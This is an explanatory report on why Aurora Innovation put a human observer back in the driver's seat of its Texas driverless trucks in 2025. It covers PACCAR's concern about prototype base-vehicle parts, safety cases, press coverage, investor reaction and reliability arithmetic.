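# Aurora's return of a human observer to the driver's seat of its driverless trucks in 2025

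## The trucks Aurora launched in Texas in spring 2025

Aurora Innovation is an American company that develops a self-driving system for heavy trucks. On 27 April 2025 it began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. On 16 May it announced that it would put a human observer back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the trucks.

### Aurora, PACCAR and the 2021 agreement

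Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, helped to lead the Google project that became Waymo before founding Aurora with Sterling Anderson and Drew Bagnell. The company makes the Aurora Driver, a system of sensors, a computer and software that drives trucks built by other companies, so it depends on truck makers. Its two big partners at the time were Volvo and PACCAR, of Bellevue, Washington, which sells trucks under the Kenworth, Peterbilt and DAF names.

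In January 2021, PACCAR and Aurora signed what PACCAR called a global, strategic agreement to develop, test and sell autonomous Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. PACCAR would provide "autonomous-enabled vehicles", and Aurora would provide the self-driving hardware, the software and the services needed to run the trucks. They planned to have the first models, the Kenworth T680 and the Peterbilt 579, on North American roads within "the next several years".

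The agreement also covered vehicle validation at the PACCAR Technical Center and production support in PACCAR's factories. Validation means testing whether a finished vehicle does what its maker intended, so the plan included a testing role for PACCAR from the start. PACCAR did not specify in its announcement which tests a truck had to pass, or whether Aurora could run trucks with an empty driver's seat before they passed.

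PACCAR spokesman Ken Hastings said in FreightWaves' *PACCAR and Aurora to build autonomous trucks* that the trucks carrying the Aurora Driver in 2021 were demonstration vehicles without the necessary safety redundancies. The next generation would have duplicate steering and braking, plus a PACCAR software platform designed to connect to Aurora's system.

### Which company supplies what

The base vehicle is the truck without its self-driving system, the Aurora Driver. It includes the engine, chassis, steering, brakes, wiring and power supply. The Aurora Driver's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) send data to a computer, and its software plans a path. The computer then sends commands for steering, acceleration and braking, which the base vehicle must carry out.

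Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, describes fitting the company's system to vehicles that already met federal safety standards. Aurora and the truck makers worked together on the technical requirements and the connections between the system and the trucks.

In an ordinary truck, the driver is a large part of the backup. If the power steering fails, a person can still turn the wheel by force and get onto the shoulder. A driverless truck can't steer if its only steering motor fails, so it needs a second way to steer, a second way to brake and a second source of power for both.

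Aurora's software constantly checks the truck for faults. When a check fails, the software grades the severity of the fault, and if continuing would be unsafe, it plots a route to a safe stopping place, preferably on a frontage road just off the highway. The truck then has to drive there with one part already broken, so it needs backups. These also have to be independent of each other, because two steering motors on a single power supply would both stop if that supply failed. Aurora said it aimed to separate the duplicate parts so that they would be very unlikely to fail together for the same reason.

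At launch, Aurora (2025) listed redundant braking, steering, power, sensing, controls, computing, cooling and communication on its trucks, but did not say which it supplied and which PACCAR supplied. PACCAR's Kenworth brand had been more specific when it showed a prototype T680 carrying the Aurora Driver. It described the truck platform as having new control interfaces and redundant braking, steering and power systems. Sensing and computing belong to the Aurora Driver. So by PACCAR's description, the three backups that matter most when something mechanical or electrical breaks were part of the truck platform, not the Aurora Driver. Olsen, speaking for Kenworth about the same prototype, told Heavy Duty Trucking that redundant steering, braking and power generation were not yet available at the necessary scale.

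Volvo's arrangement looked similar. Aurora wrote in *Guided by safety* that Volvo designs, develops and installs the redundant systems, and that Aurora then validates the truck for driverless use.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries used safety cases before self-driving companies did. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test result, an analysis or a documented procedure.

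Aurora's top claim was that its self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims supported it. One covered normal driving, and another covered driving "in presence of faults and failures", which is what the backup brakes and steering are for. The other three dealt with learning from problems, with misuse and unavoidable events, and with the company's trustworthiness.

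While Aurora had people at the wheel, its safety case relied partly on their training and their ability to control the truck. A safety case for an empty driver's seat has to replace those points with claims about the machine.

Aurora "closes" a safety case when it judges the claims adequately supported. The decision is made internally by a Safety Review Board of senior Aurora leaders, who review the evidence. If a requirement fails its test, the board can have the risk fixed or reduced, or accept it. In 2024 an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited how Aurora managed safety, but the audit did not assess whether a given truck was ready. Aurora also briefed federal and Texas agencies before the launch, though it did not describe the briefings as approvals. Texas already allowed driverless vehicles.

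Aurora closed the last software and vehicle claims in April 2025, according to its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Its launch release described the truck platform as "validated and approved by Aurora for driverless operations on public roads" and mentioned PACCAR once, in a list of partners near the end.

### Safety drivers, observers and remote assistants

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes control when needed. Aurora's term is "vehicle operator", and it calls the operator at the wheel the pilot. Pilots hold commercial licenses, are responsible for the safety of the truck and everyone around it, and can switch the system off by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. Government Technology reported that Aurora's trucks had hauled freight in Texas since 2021 with a vehicle operator aboard.

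Aurora uses "observer" to mean someone who rides in the truck but does not take over while the system is driving. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that observers were there to "assist with a timely recovery" if the truck pulled over because of a burst tire, for example, or weather outside its limits, and that they did not take part in the decision to pull over. In the Axios article *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, Aurora said the observer could then switch the truck to manual and finish the trip.

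The press sometimes confused the observer's role with a safety driver's. When the observer moved to the front in May, Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) said the person could "intervene if needed", which is closer to a safety driver's role than to anything Aurora had described.

Remote assistants work from Aurora offices in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. They can see a truck's sensor feeds and offer advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but they cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

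### The launch

In April 2024, Aurora planned to have 20 driverless trucks on Interstate 45 between the Dallas and Houston areas by late that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tractor-trailers with no one aboard?* (2024). It launched about four months late, with one truck. "We start with a single one," Aurora's communications head, Jake Martin, told Government Technology shortly before the launch, adding that tens of trucks would follow by the end of 2025.

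On the first run, on Sunday 27 April, the truck took a trailer south to Houston and came back to Dallas with a load of pastries. Urmson rode in the back. Aurora announced the service on Thursday 1 May. Its launch customers were Uber Freight, which matches loads with trucks, and Hirschbach Motor Lines, which carries refrigerated goods. Both had already used Aurora's trucks with safety drivers aboard, in a pilot program that had delivered more than 10,000 loads over three million autonomous miles.

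The route connected an Aurora terminal in south Dallas with another in north Houston. The finance chief, David Maday, put the round trip at roughly 400 miles and eight hours on the investor call of 8 May, transcribed in Aurora's *AUR Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025). That figure makes the scale of the operation easy to work out:

| Date in 2025 | Driverless miles Aurora reported | Approximate round trips at 400 miles each |
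|---|---|---|
| 1 May | over 1,200 | 3 |
| 8 May | over 4,000 | 10 |
| 16 May | over 6,000 | 15 |

By 8 May Aurora was scheduling two trucks a day. This was a working freight service, but a very small one.

At launch, the trucks could run without a driver only in daytime and clear weather, pulling 53-foot refrigerated or dry van trailers. The Driverless Safety Report had listed night driving and light to medium rain among the conditions expected "at launch and as we progress" through 2025, but Aurora planned to add those two in the second half of the year. Urmson told the investors that the trucks already drove at night and in rain, but the company had not finished validating that performance.

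The truck in Aurora's launch pictures was a Peterbilt that Aurora owned. Its logos were masked, as FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* pointed out. Axios also reported that the logo had been removed or covered in photographs Aurora supplied. Neither outlet reported a reason.

### Who was in the cab

On the first trip, the driver's seat was empty but Urmson was riding in the back. "I may be in the truck, but I'm just a passenger," Urmson (2025) wrote in *Aurora Delivers*, a post drafted from the rear seat. Urmson also mentioned chatting with the team to pass the time, but did not make clear whether any of them were in the cab too.

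Aurora's early statements are less informative about the trips after that. In its launch release, Aurora gave a total of miles "without a driver". In its shareholder letter and investor call a week later, it reported daily driverless runs but did not mention a regular observer. On 16 May, Urmson (2025) mentioned the observer in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, referring to a person who had been "riding in the back of some of our trips".

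The word "some" is the best primary evidence available. Aurora also told Axios that observers had ridden along on the trips expected to run into bad weather. The trucks did not operate in bad weather, but a forecast can go wrong over eight hours. If bad weather came, the truck would pull over, and a person already aboard could get the freight moving again much sooner than one sent from a terminal.

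Several reports made broader claims than Urmson's wording supports. Trucking Dive wrote that a human observer "rides in the backseat of the truck", as if this were standard practice, and Heavy Duty Trucking said without qualification that an observer was in the sleeper at launch. By contrast, FreightWaves' *Aurora goes driverless with partners Uber Freight, Hirschbach* described a service "operating without a human driver onboard", which readers could easily have taken to mean that the cab was empty. Dallas Innovates' *In U.S. First, Aurora Launches Fully Driverless Trucking Deliveries* was more careful, noting that the first run was not completely human-free because Urmson was aboard.

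It is unclear whether any truck made the trip with nobody in it. Urmson's "some" implies that other trips had no observer, but those trips could still have carried a passenger, as the first one did. The launch release, the shareholder letter, the investor call and Urmson's two posts do not identify any run on a public road with nobody aboard. The mileage totals do not settle the question either, because Aurora counts a mile as driverless when the system has sole responsibility for the driving, even if someone is in the truck. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an Aurora truck steering around a trash can and a tire with no one on board, but that was in 2024, on a test track in Pittsburgh.

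## PACCAR's request in May 2025 and how it was received

Urmson announced the change on Friday 16 May 2025, in three short paragraphs on Aurora's website. Some later accounts give the wrong date. For example, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) dates the announcement to 20 May.

### The post of 16 May

According to Urmson, PACCAR had asked Aurora to put someone behind the wheel because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". A prototype part has not finished the testing and approval its maker requires for series production. It may work well on a given truck, but the maker does not yet have evidence that copies built on a production line will keep working after years of use.

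The word "their" indicates that the parts belonged to PACCAR's truck, not to Aurora's sensors and computers. Urmson did not identify the parts further or explain what PACCAR feared might happen. The prototypes could have been anything from a backup steering motor to a wiring bracket, which would justify very different amounts of worry.

Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident an observer in the driver's seat was "not required to operate the truck safely," citing nearly 10,000 requirements, 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles.

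A requirement is something the truck must do, and a test checks whether the truck does it in a particular situation. The first two figures work out at about 270 tests per requirement. But Urmson did not break the total down, so it is unclear how many tests involved the base vehicle, how many exercised the prototype parts, and how many took place in simulation. Testing lane changes, for example, does not show how long a steering motor lasts. The total therefore can't settle a disagreement about a component.

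The mileage is even weaker evidence, because 6,000 miles is far too few to show much about a part that should fail very rarely. If the trucks covered all 6,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of miles) would give 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below one in 2,000 miles. A round trip between Dallas and Houston is about 400 miles, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure every five round trips. Nobody suggested that Aurora's trucks failed anywhere near that often.

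Urmson also wrote that the change had "no impact on our near, mid and long-term development plans". A week later, Aurora's spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that those plans included tens of driverless trucks by the end of 2025, a third generation of hardware from the supplier Continental, and positive cash flow in 2028. Aurora also intended to reach El Paso and Phoenix by the end of 2025.

Aurora counts a mile as driverless even with an observer in the front seat, so it could meet a target for driverless trucks or miles without ever emptying the cab. The observer does make its business case harder to defend. In March, Aurora had argued in *Autonomous Trucks 101 with PACCAR and Werner* (2025) that autonomous trucks would pay off because they can run around the clock, while a human must stop after 11 hours of driving. If every truck has to carry an observer, someone has to pay that person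 and provide relief.

Urmson did not say when the observer would leave the seat. In July 2026 Aurora unveiled trucks that would not need a human in the cab, but International built them, not PACCAR (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). Urmson also did not say when PACCAR had made its request. The phrase "after much consideration" suggests that the companies had discussed it for a while, possibly since before the launch.

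### What the observer was there to do

According to Urmson's post, PACCAR wanted "a person" in the driver's seat. Aurora supplied an observer who "will not operate the vehicle". The post does not make clear whether PACCAR had wanted someone who would grab the wheel if a part failed, and press reports gave several incompatible accounts of this.

The claim that the observer could "intervene if needed" came from a Bloomberg story, which Insurance Journal and Transport Topics both carried, the latter as *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat*. The freight newsletter FreightCaviar picked up the claim from Transport Topics. Its article *Aurora Adds Human Back to Autonomous Trucks at Paccar’s Request* (2025) described the observer as "ready to intervene if necessary" and attributed this to Urmson's post, which does not contain the claim.

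Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks* described the observers as monitoring the system "just as they have for years". But the people who had monitored it for years were vehicle operators, whose job was to take control. FreightWaves, by contrast, wrote that humans were back "only as window dressing".

Aurora's spokesperson complained to Heavy Duty Trucking that the media were confusing observers with drivers. The spokesperson said observers "do not operate or intervene" while the truck is in driverless mode, help only once it has pulled over, and "could be in any seat". Trucking Dive later added a clarification about the observer's role to its story.

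Bloomberg and Aurora may both have been right, because Bloomberg was describing what the observer could physically do and Aurora was describing what it had told the observer to do. Observers are there partly to finish a stopped trip by hand, so the controls must work and the observers must be able to drive. When a reporter for Michigan Public's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025) rode in one of the Peterbilts that autumn, the observer in the front seat was A.J. Jenkins, a longtime truck driver who was not there to drive. Aurora did not explain what someone like Jenkins should do if he saw the truck drifting toward a barrier. It had told the press that observers don't intervene, but an experienced driver within reach of the wheel might well intervene anyway.

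Aurora's account of the observer's role makes PACCAR's request harder to understand. If a prototype steering part fails at highway speed, an observer who doesn't touch the wheel can't help in the first few seconds, and someone riding in the back could climb forward and handle the recovery just as well. Perhaps PACCAR wanted a person who would take over, and Aurora described the job more narrowly than PACCAR intended. Or PACCAR may have had another purpose, such as legal protection or following its own rules on prototype parts, that required only that someone be in the seat. The public statements from May are consistent with either explanation.

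### Whether PACCAR had agreed to the launch

Aurora's spokesperson also told Heavy Duty Trucking that neither safety concerns nor any recently discovered technical issue had prompted the move. The denial of safety concerns is consistent with Urmson's post as an account of Aurora's own view. It is less convincing as an account of the view of PACCAR, which had asked for a person because it did not yet consider certain parts finished.

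If nobody had found anything new wrong with the trucks, PACCAR's reason for wanting a person in the driver's seat probably already existed on 27 April, when Aurora sent out the first truck with nobody in that seat. Either PACCAR had accepted the launch and changed its mind within three weeks, or it had never accepted it.

On 14 May, two days before Urmson's post, the short seller Bleecker Street Research claimed that PACCAR objected to the driver's removal. TipRanks' *Bleecker Street short Aurora Innovation, says far behind on viable model* quoted the firm as finding that PACCAR was "apparently not on board with the company removing the safety driver". Bleecker Street's funds were betting against Aurora at the time and stood to profit if Aurora's share price fell. According to Bloomberg's summary, the firm also claimed that Aurora had not obtained PACCAR's permission to commercialize the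 trucks and that PACCAR expected the technology to take longer. It argued more broadly that Aurora could not scale up as planned.

Aurora declined to comment on the report when Bloomberg asked. It told Axios that for the time being it owned and operated its trucks, and that it had validated and approved them for driverless use itself. In that statement, Aurora did not claim that PACCAR had also approved the launch.

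Bleecker Street stood to profit from alarming Aurora's shareholders, which is a good reason to distrust its tone and predictions. But events almost immediately supported its account of PACCAR's attitude. PACCAR's request is what you would expect if the two companies had disagreed about the launch, and Bloomberg's reporters also took Urmson's post as a sign of disagreement. The request doesn't show that Aurora needed PACCAR's permission to run trucks it owned, or that Aurora had asked for permission and been refused.

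Later in 2025 a second short seller, Kerrisdale, wrote in a report carried by Hedge Fund Alpha (2025) that Aurora had deployed its trucks "apparently without the permission of its own OEM partner". (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is here the truck maker.) The claim was well known by then, so Kerrisdale's repetition of it adds little evidence.

PACCAR declined to comment to Axios and Trucking Dive and did not reply to Bloomberg. The only trace of an earlier statement is in *Aurora to place humans back in drivers seat after Paccar disapproval*, a news brief from MarkLines, a car-industry data company. According to MarkLines, PACCAR had publicly objected to what Aurora was doing with its trucks, and a report that MarkLines did not name had quoted PACCAR's spokesperson as saying "We will not agree to commercialize". This partial quotation is thin evidence because it does not establish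 what PACCAR was refusing to commercialize or what would have changed its mind. If it is genuine, it supports Bleecker Street's version over the idea that PACCAR had been content until mid-May.

Aurora's spokesperson pointed Heavy Duty Trucking to what the magazine called a recent comment by Paul Konasewich, general manager of the PACCAR Innovation Center, about building a foundation for large numbers of autonomous trucks. "We're not here to do 100 or even a thousand," Konasewich had said. The comment came from a panel discussion that Aurora had written up on 27 March, a month before the launch and seven weeks before Urmson announced PACCAR's request. It is decent evidence that PACCAR wanted to sell autonomous trucks eventually, but it has no bearing on whether PACCAR wanted the driver's seat empty in April 2025.

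*Was Aurora Driver-Out a Head Fake?*, published in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, asked the sharpest questions. It asked how many trips had carried an observer, whether an observer had ever taken control, and whether something an observer reported had frightened PACCAR into making the request. It also noted that PACCAR had not published even a congratulatory post when the trucks launched. The business behind the newsletter sells market intelligence to institutional investors, and the piece was excitable in tone, calling the episode a "full-blown crisis" and asking whether Volvo would now reconsider its own partnership with Aurora.

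A few days later, Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that the observers did not take over driving and that no newly found fault had prompted the change. It did not say how many trips had carried an observer or whether PACCAR had approved the launch.

Volvo, Aurora's other truck maker, told Axios that it would keep a safety driver in the seat until "we have thoroughly evaluated all factors" and judged that removing the driver was right. By saying "we," Volvo spoke of this as a decision it would make itself.

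### The share price

Aurora's shares fell steeply in the week of the request, but much of the fall came before Urmson's post. On Tuesday 13 May, Uber, Aurora's largest shareholder, announced $1 billion of notes that it could repay in Aurora shares. Beckerman's (2025) *Aurora Innovation Slips on Uber Plan to Sell $1B of Exchangeable Notes*, for Dow Jones, reported that the stock had closed that day at $7.32 and dropped 16% in after-hours trading. On Wednesday it recovered part of that loss and ended 6.3% down, which Barchart's *Why Uber-Backed Aurora Innovation Stock Sank Today* attributed to the notes. Bleecker Street's report carries the same date, so its effect on the share price cannot be cleanly separated from that of the notes.

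| Date in May 2025 | News | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 13 | Uber announces its notes | $7.32 |
| Wednesday 14 | Bleecker Street's report | about $6.86 |
| Friday 16 | Urmson's post | $6.70 |
| Monday 19 | First full trading day after the post | $6.28 |

The best measure of how investors took the news about the observer is the share price on Monday 19 May, which fell 6.27% while the wider market rose slightly. Kalkine's *Why Aurora Innovation, Inc. (AUR) Went Down Today* blamed the observer for the fall. The company was worth around $11 billion, so its value dropped by roughly $700 million. The Road to Autonomy pointed out that Urmson had published during trading hours on Friday, so Friday's price may already have included some of the reaction. Axios reported that the stock was down nearly 25% in five sessions and attributed the fall to Anderson's departure and to Bleecker Street,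 without mentioning Uber's notes.

Wall Street analysts' ratings are little help in judging the reaction, because every note listed in MarketBeat's article on the stock was older than Urmson's post. *Aurora Innovation (NASDAQ:AUR) Shares Down 7.2%* counted five analysts recommending the stock and four neutral, with an average target price of $10.75. In the most recent note, Canaccord Genuity raised its target to $15 on 2 May, the day after Aurora announced the launch.

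### The press, a union and the OECD

Axios' *Aurora's driverless speed bump* (2025) treated the change as an embarrassment for the industry's leader but not a disaster. It called the change "another" speed bump because Sterling Anderson, Aurora's co-founder and chief product officer, had just left for a senior job at General Motors. Bloomberg also noted the earlier departures of the general counsel and the head of engineering.

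None of this coverage offered evidence that Anderson's exit and PACCAR's request had caused one another, although Anderson had sat beside Konasewich on the panel in March. FreightCaviar (2025) had reported the departure by 9 May, a week before Urmson's post.

Heavy Duty Trucking asked whether the move was a setback or just more of the caution that autonomous vehicle developers had shown for a decade, and relied mostly on Aurora's spokesperson for an answer. The news spread slowly elsewhere, and on 28 May the New York Post was still running a headline about the trucks' first 1,200 miles.

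The Transport Workers Union, which campaigns against driverless trucks and buses, saw PACCAR's request as a sign of its own influence. Federal rules require a broken-down truck to have warning triangles placed on the road, which can't be done if nobody is aboard. In January the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had refused to let Aurora and other companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead. In the union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter*, its president, John Samuelsen, argued that this ruling was "having its intended effect" and forcing the industry to slow down.

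The triangle rule is a poor explanation for this change, though it is an obstacle to running empty trucks. Neither company had cited it as a reason, and a person in the back of the cab can set up triangles as easily as one in the front. On triangles, Aurora had told TechCrunch that "a vehicle with operators won't be far away" if a truck broke down.

The episode also entered a public database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) classed it as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The main reason given for the label was that truck drivers might lose their jobs, not that a prototype part might break. Software generated the text, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's view.

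The database also classified the entry's 18 news articles inconsistently. It labelled Bloomberg's 16 May story a hazard, but labelled a story with the same headline and date on the Indian news site Mint "complementary information".

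## What the two companies told investors in July 2025, and who validates what

PACCAR declined to comment on its request in May. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, faced questions about it on 22 July 2025, on the company's quarterly investor call. Urmson answered similar questions on Aurora's call eight days later.

### The two calls

Walter Piecyk, a partner at the research firm LightShed, was the last person to question Feight. According to MarketBeat's *PACCAR Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he asked why PACCAR had wanted a driver back in the seat, how Aurora's trucks differed from other PACCAR trucks that used autonomous technology, and when PACCAR would be comfortable with the driver leaving.

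Feight answered mostly in general terms. He said PACCAR was still developing its autonomous vehicle platform and that Aurora was making good progress, as were its competitors Kodiak and Stack. He called safety PACCAR's "true north" and said "having the driver in seems like the smartest idea". He did not mention prototype parts or explain how the other PACCAR trucks differed.

Piecyk tried again. He pointed out that Aurora had no future if it always needed a driver, and asked what PACCAR would have to see "to permit" an empty driver's seat in its trucks. Feight replied that PACCAR never discusses when a product will go into production, and that it would have "that conversation" when things were "validated, completed production".

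Feight did not dispute the word "permit", and said "driver" where Aurora insisted on "observer". But Piecyk had used both "permit" and "driver" first, so Feight's wording is weak evidence of what PACCAR had asked for.

On 30 July, Chris Pierce of the investment bank Needham asked Urmson whether PACCAR's emphasis on validated production had come as a surprise. MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) quotes Urmson as replying that "there's a truck and there's a driver". The truck makers develop the truck and Aurora develops the driver. The trucks then in service still had some of the truck makers' prototype parts. Urmson did not say whether Aurora had been surprised.

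Aman Gupta of Goldman Sachs asked what had to happen before both companies would feel comfortable removing the observer. "From Aurora's perspective, we are comfortable today," Urmson said. He said the observer was there out of respect for the partnership, and that PACCAR's reason was "really about their process" and the prototype parts. He expected the observer to leave when PACCAR launched its autonomy-enabled truck, which is designed to take a self-driving system. PACCAR had just built the first prototypes and was testing them.

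That made the observer's departure depend on a product launch. TTNews' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones* (2025) compared the two calls and noted that PACCAR had offered no timeline for the launch. Urmson called the observer temporary and the cost minimal; a minimal cost is plausible for a fleet of three trucks.

The two chief executives' accounts of the facts were consistent, but they disagreed about whether unfinished parts are a reason to keep someone in the driver's seat. Aurora was willing to run early hardware with nobody at the wheel, but PACCAR was not. Aurora's own equipment was not yet in volume production either. Urmson told the investors that Aurora was only then moving from in-house assembly to a contract manufacturer, Fabrinet.

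### Two approvals with different purposes

Aurora uses a safety case to decide whether it can run a particular kind of truck in particular conditions. It prepares separate cases for different trucks and different ways of using them. Aurora (2022) put the case for driving with an operator at about 200 claims and the case for driving without one at almost 500. A third case, for driverless trucks that customers own and run themselves, would need about 550. Aurora closed a new case when it moved to another maker's truck (Aurora, 2026).

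A team inside Aurora gathers the evidence for each claim, and other Aurora staff, called Safety Case Leads, judge whether it is good enough. In the last stage, according to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* (2024), the company's leaders weigh the safety case together with commercial performance and business and legal considerations. This stage involves Urmson and Aurora's safety, engineering, business, legal and product experts, and its description includes no approval by a truck maker.

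PACCAR's production validation is meant to show that factory-built copies of a truck will last for years, even if customers neglect them. PACCAR has not published its tests for autonomous trucks, and Feight gave investors no detail beyond the phrase about completed production.

The two companies could therefore both have been right about the same part. Aurora had three driverless trucks, which ran between its own terminals, and it controlled their inspection and maintenance before and after each trip. If it doubted a steering motor, it could replace the motor every few weeks. An ordinary trucking company would not accept such frequent replacements, and PACCAR could not sell it a truck that needed them.

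Aurora had once planned for the truck and the Aurora Driver to reach readiness separately. A roadmap in *Delivering the benefits of self-driving technology safely, quickly, and broadly* (Interiano, 2022) has one milestone for closing the "Aurora Driver Safety Case" and another, at commercial launch, for closing a safety case "inclusive of truck platform". It also lists a "scalable, autonomy-enabled truck platform" as a deliverable. In July 2025 PACCAR had only prototypes of such a truck, which suggests that Aurora launched on an interim vehicle.

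### Whether Aurora's safety case covers the base vehicle

In its published framework, Aurora (2023) applies the claim about faults and failures to the whole "self-driving vehicle", so the claim covers a broken PACCAR steering motor as well as a broken Aurora camera.

The source of the evidence is less clear. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) says that "evidence produced by our employees" ultimately satisfies the lowest-level claims. Those employees can test a PACCAR truck, but they probably know less than PACCAR and its suppliers about how a part wears out. Aurora published only the top four levels of the framework, and they don't explain how it obtains that knowledge.

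In its Driverless Safety Report, Aurora said that for the base vehicle it relied on the truck makers' "experience and expertise" and on certification to federal safety standards. That certification is little help in validating a truck for driverless use. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a paper from Aurora, Beuse and Lieu (2023) acknowledge that no federal standard specifically sets performance requirements for automated driving systems. An ordinary truck with no backup steering can meet the federal standards.

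Two voluntary standards deal with evidence from suppliers. ISO 26262, the main international standard on dangerous failures in vehicle electronics, requires companies that share the development of a safety-related system to agree in writing who does which work and what results they will exchange. It also allows a supplier to develop a part using assumptions about the vehicle it will go into, but whoever installs the part must check those assumptions. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, allows separate assessment of a component, provided the overall safety case respects the component's assumptions and limits.

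Under either standard, Aurora would want PACCAR's results for the prototype parts, or results of its own good enough to replace them. Aurora says its safety process draws on ISO 26262. But the companies have not published an agreement on which company supplies which evidence, so outsiders can't tell what PACCAR gave Aurora before the launch.

Beuse and Lieu explain that UL 4600 also deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes in which a human supervises the system, and that Aurora wrote its own additional claims for that stage. The exclusion would not cover a truck whose observer does not supervise the system, even if some of the truck's parts are prototypes.

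### A steering failure at 65 mph

Suppose the main steering motor fails on an Aurora truck traveling at 65 mph, its normal highway speed. The truck covers 95 feet every second. It is about 8.5 feet wide in a 12-foot lane, which leaves 1.75 feet on each side. If it is pointing one degree away from the direction of the road, it will start to leave its lane in about one second, so it has to detect the failure and switch to its backup in less time than that.

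| Step | What someone has to show | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The main motor fails | How often this happens, and after how much wear | PACCAR and its supplier |
| The truck detects the failure | The motor reports its faults, and Aurora's software recognises them | PACCAR for the motor, Aurora for the software |
| The backup motor takes over | It responds in time and has not failed for the same reason | PACCAR, perhaps with tests by Aurora |
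| The software plans a stop | It chooses a safe place and a safe path | Aurora |
| The truck drives there and stops | The backup lasts long enough, and the software can steer with it | Both companies |

Aurora has documented its software's part in this. The rest of the right-hand column is inferred mainly from PACCAR's and Kenworth's descriptions of the backup steering as part of their truck.

Daimler and Torc, its self-driving subsidiary, divide the hardware in much the same way. OEM Off-Highway's *Daimler Trucks Develops Autonomous Truck Platform for SAE Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles* lists braking, steering, low-voltage power and communications as the systems Daimler duplicates in its truck. Torc says the steering has several servo motors and the brakes have multiple controllers and an air-pressure backup.

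Aurora has demonstrated the later steps on a real truck. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the truck put on its hazard lights, slowed down and pulled over, and that Aurora had first tested its fault management system extensively in simulation. Simulation is a good way to test the software's decisions, but an engineer has to program in how a failing steering motor behaves, and nobody has much experience with a prototype motor.

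The third step in the table also depends heavily on the two motors failing independently. Suppose each motor fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and the truck needs three minutes (0.05 hours) to reach a safe place. If the failures are independent, the second motor fails within three minutes of the first at a rate of 2 × (1/10,000) × (0.05/10,000), or about once in a billion hours. The factor of 2 accounts for either motor failing first.

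Suppose that 1% of a motor's failures also disable the other one, perhaps because both depend on the same connector. The truck would then lose all steering power about once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small flaw in the wiring could matter more than the quality of either motor. PACCAR's engineers are in the best position to find such a flaw because they know how the truck is put together.

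### What 6,000 miles can show about a part

Engineers usually state failure rates per hour, not per mile. At 60 mph, the 6,000 driverless miles that Urmson cited in May take 100 hours. The following calculation is illustrative and does not estimate how often PACCAR's parts fail.

If a part fails at a constant rate of *r* times per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 hours is e^(−100*r*), which drops to 5% when 100*r* is about 3. The rule of thumb about dividing three by the miles driven comes from the same calculation. 100 hours without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the part fails less than about 3 times per 100 hours, or once every 33 hours.

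By the end of June the total had passed 20,000 miles, according to Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025). That is about 333 hours, which would lower the limit to roughly one failure every 111 hours. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Demonstrating that from driving data alone would take 300 million hours, or 18 billion miles, without a failure.

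Aurora had long accepted the general point. Aurora (2021) quoted the research organisation RAND's estimate that proving reliability on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

Bench and track tests can supply much of the missing evidence. Engineers can run a steering motor day and night while heating, freezing and shaking it to produce years of wear in weeks. They can also cut the motor's power on a test track and measure how quickly the backup responds. They would learn far more about the backup from a few hundred deliberate failures than from 100 hours on Interstate 45, when it may never have been needed.

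Aurora had also driven three million miles with safety drivers in its pilot program, or about 50,000 hours at 60 mph. These miles are useful evidence about any part that was on the trucks throughout. But PACCAR told FreightWaves in 2021 that the trucks then carrying Aurora's system lacked the necessary backups, so the earliest miles are probably not evidence about the backups Aurora needed in 2025.

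### Why PACCAR may have wanted someone in the seat

The request could have come from technical risk, from concern about liability and reputation, or from a routine rule about unfinished parts.

Technical risk as the reason for PACCAR's request fits the public statements reasonably well. Urmson blamed prototype parts, and Feight talked about safety and validation. But the request left the trucks running at highway speed on the same parts, and Aurora said that no newly discovered fault had prompted it. PACCAR seems to have been more concerned about missing evidence than about a known defect.

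An observer who never intervened would do little to reduce that risk, though they might notice a warning light or a vibration from the front seat and report it after the trip. Help after a stop is also useful, since in late 2024 Aurora expected about one load in ten to need some on-site support at launch, but the helper doesn't have to sit in the front. Aurora's spokesperson told Trucking Dive (2025) that the company ran the software "as if there's nobody behind the wheel".

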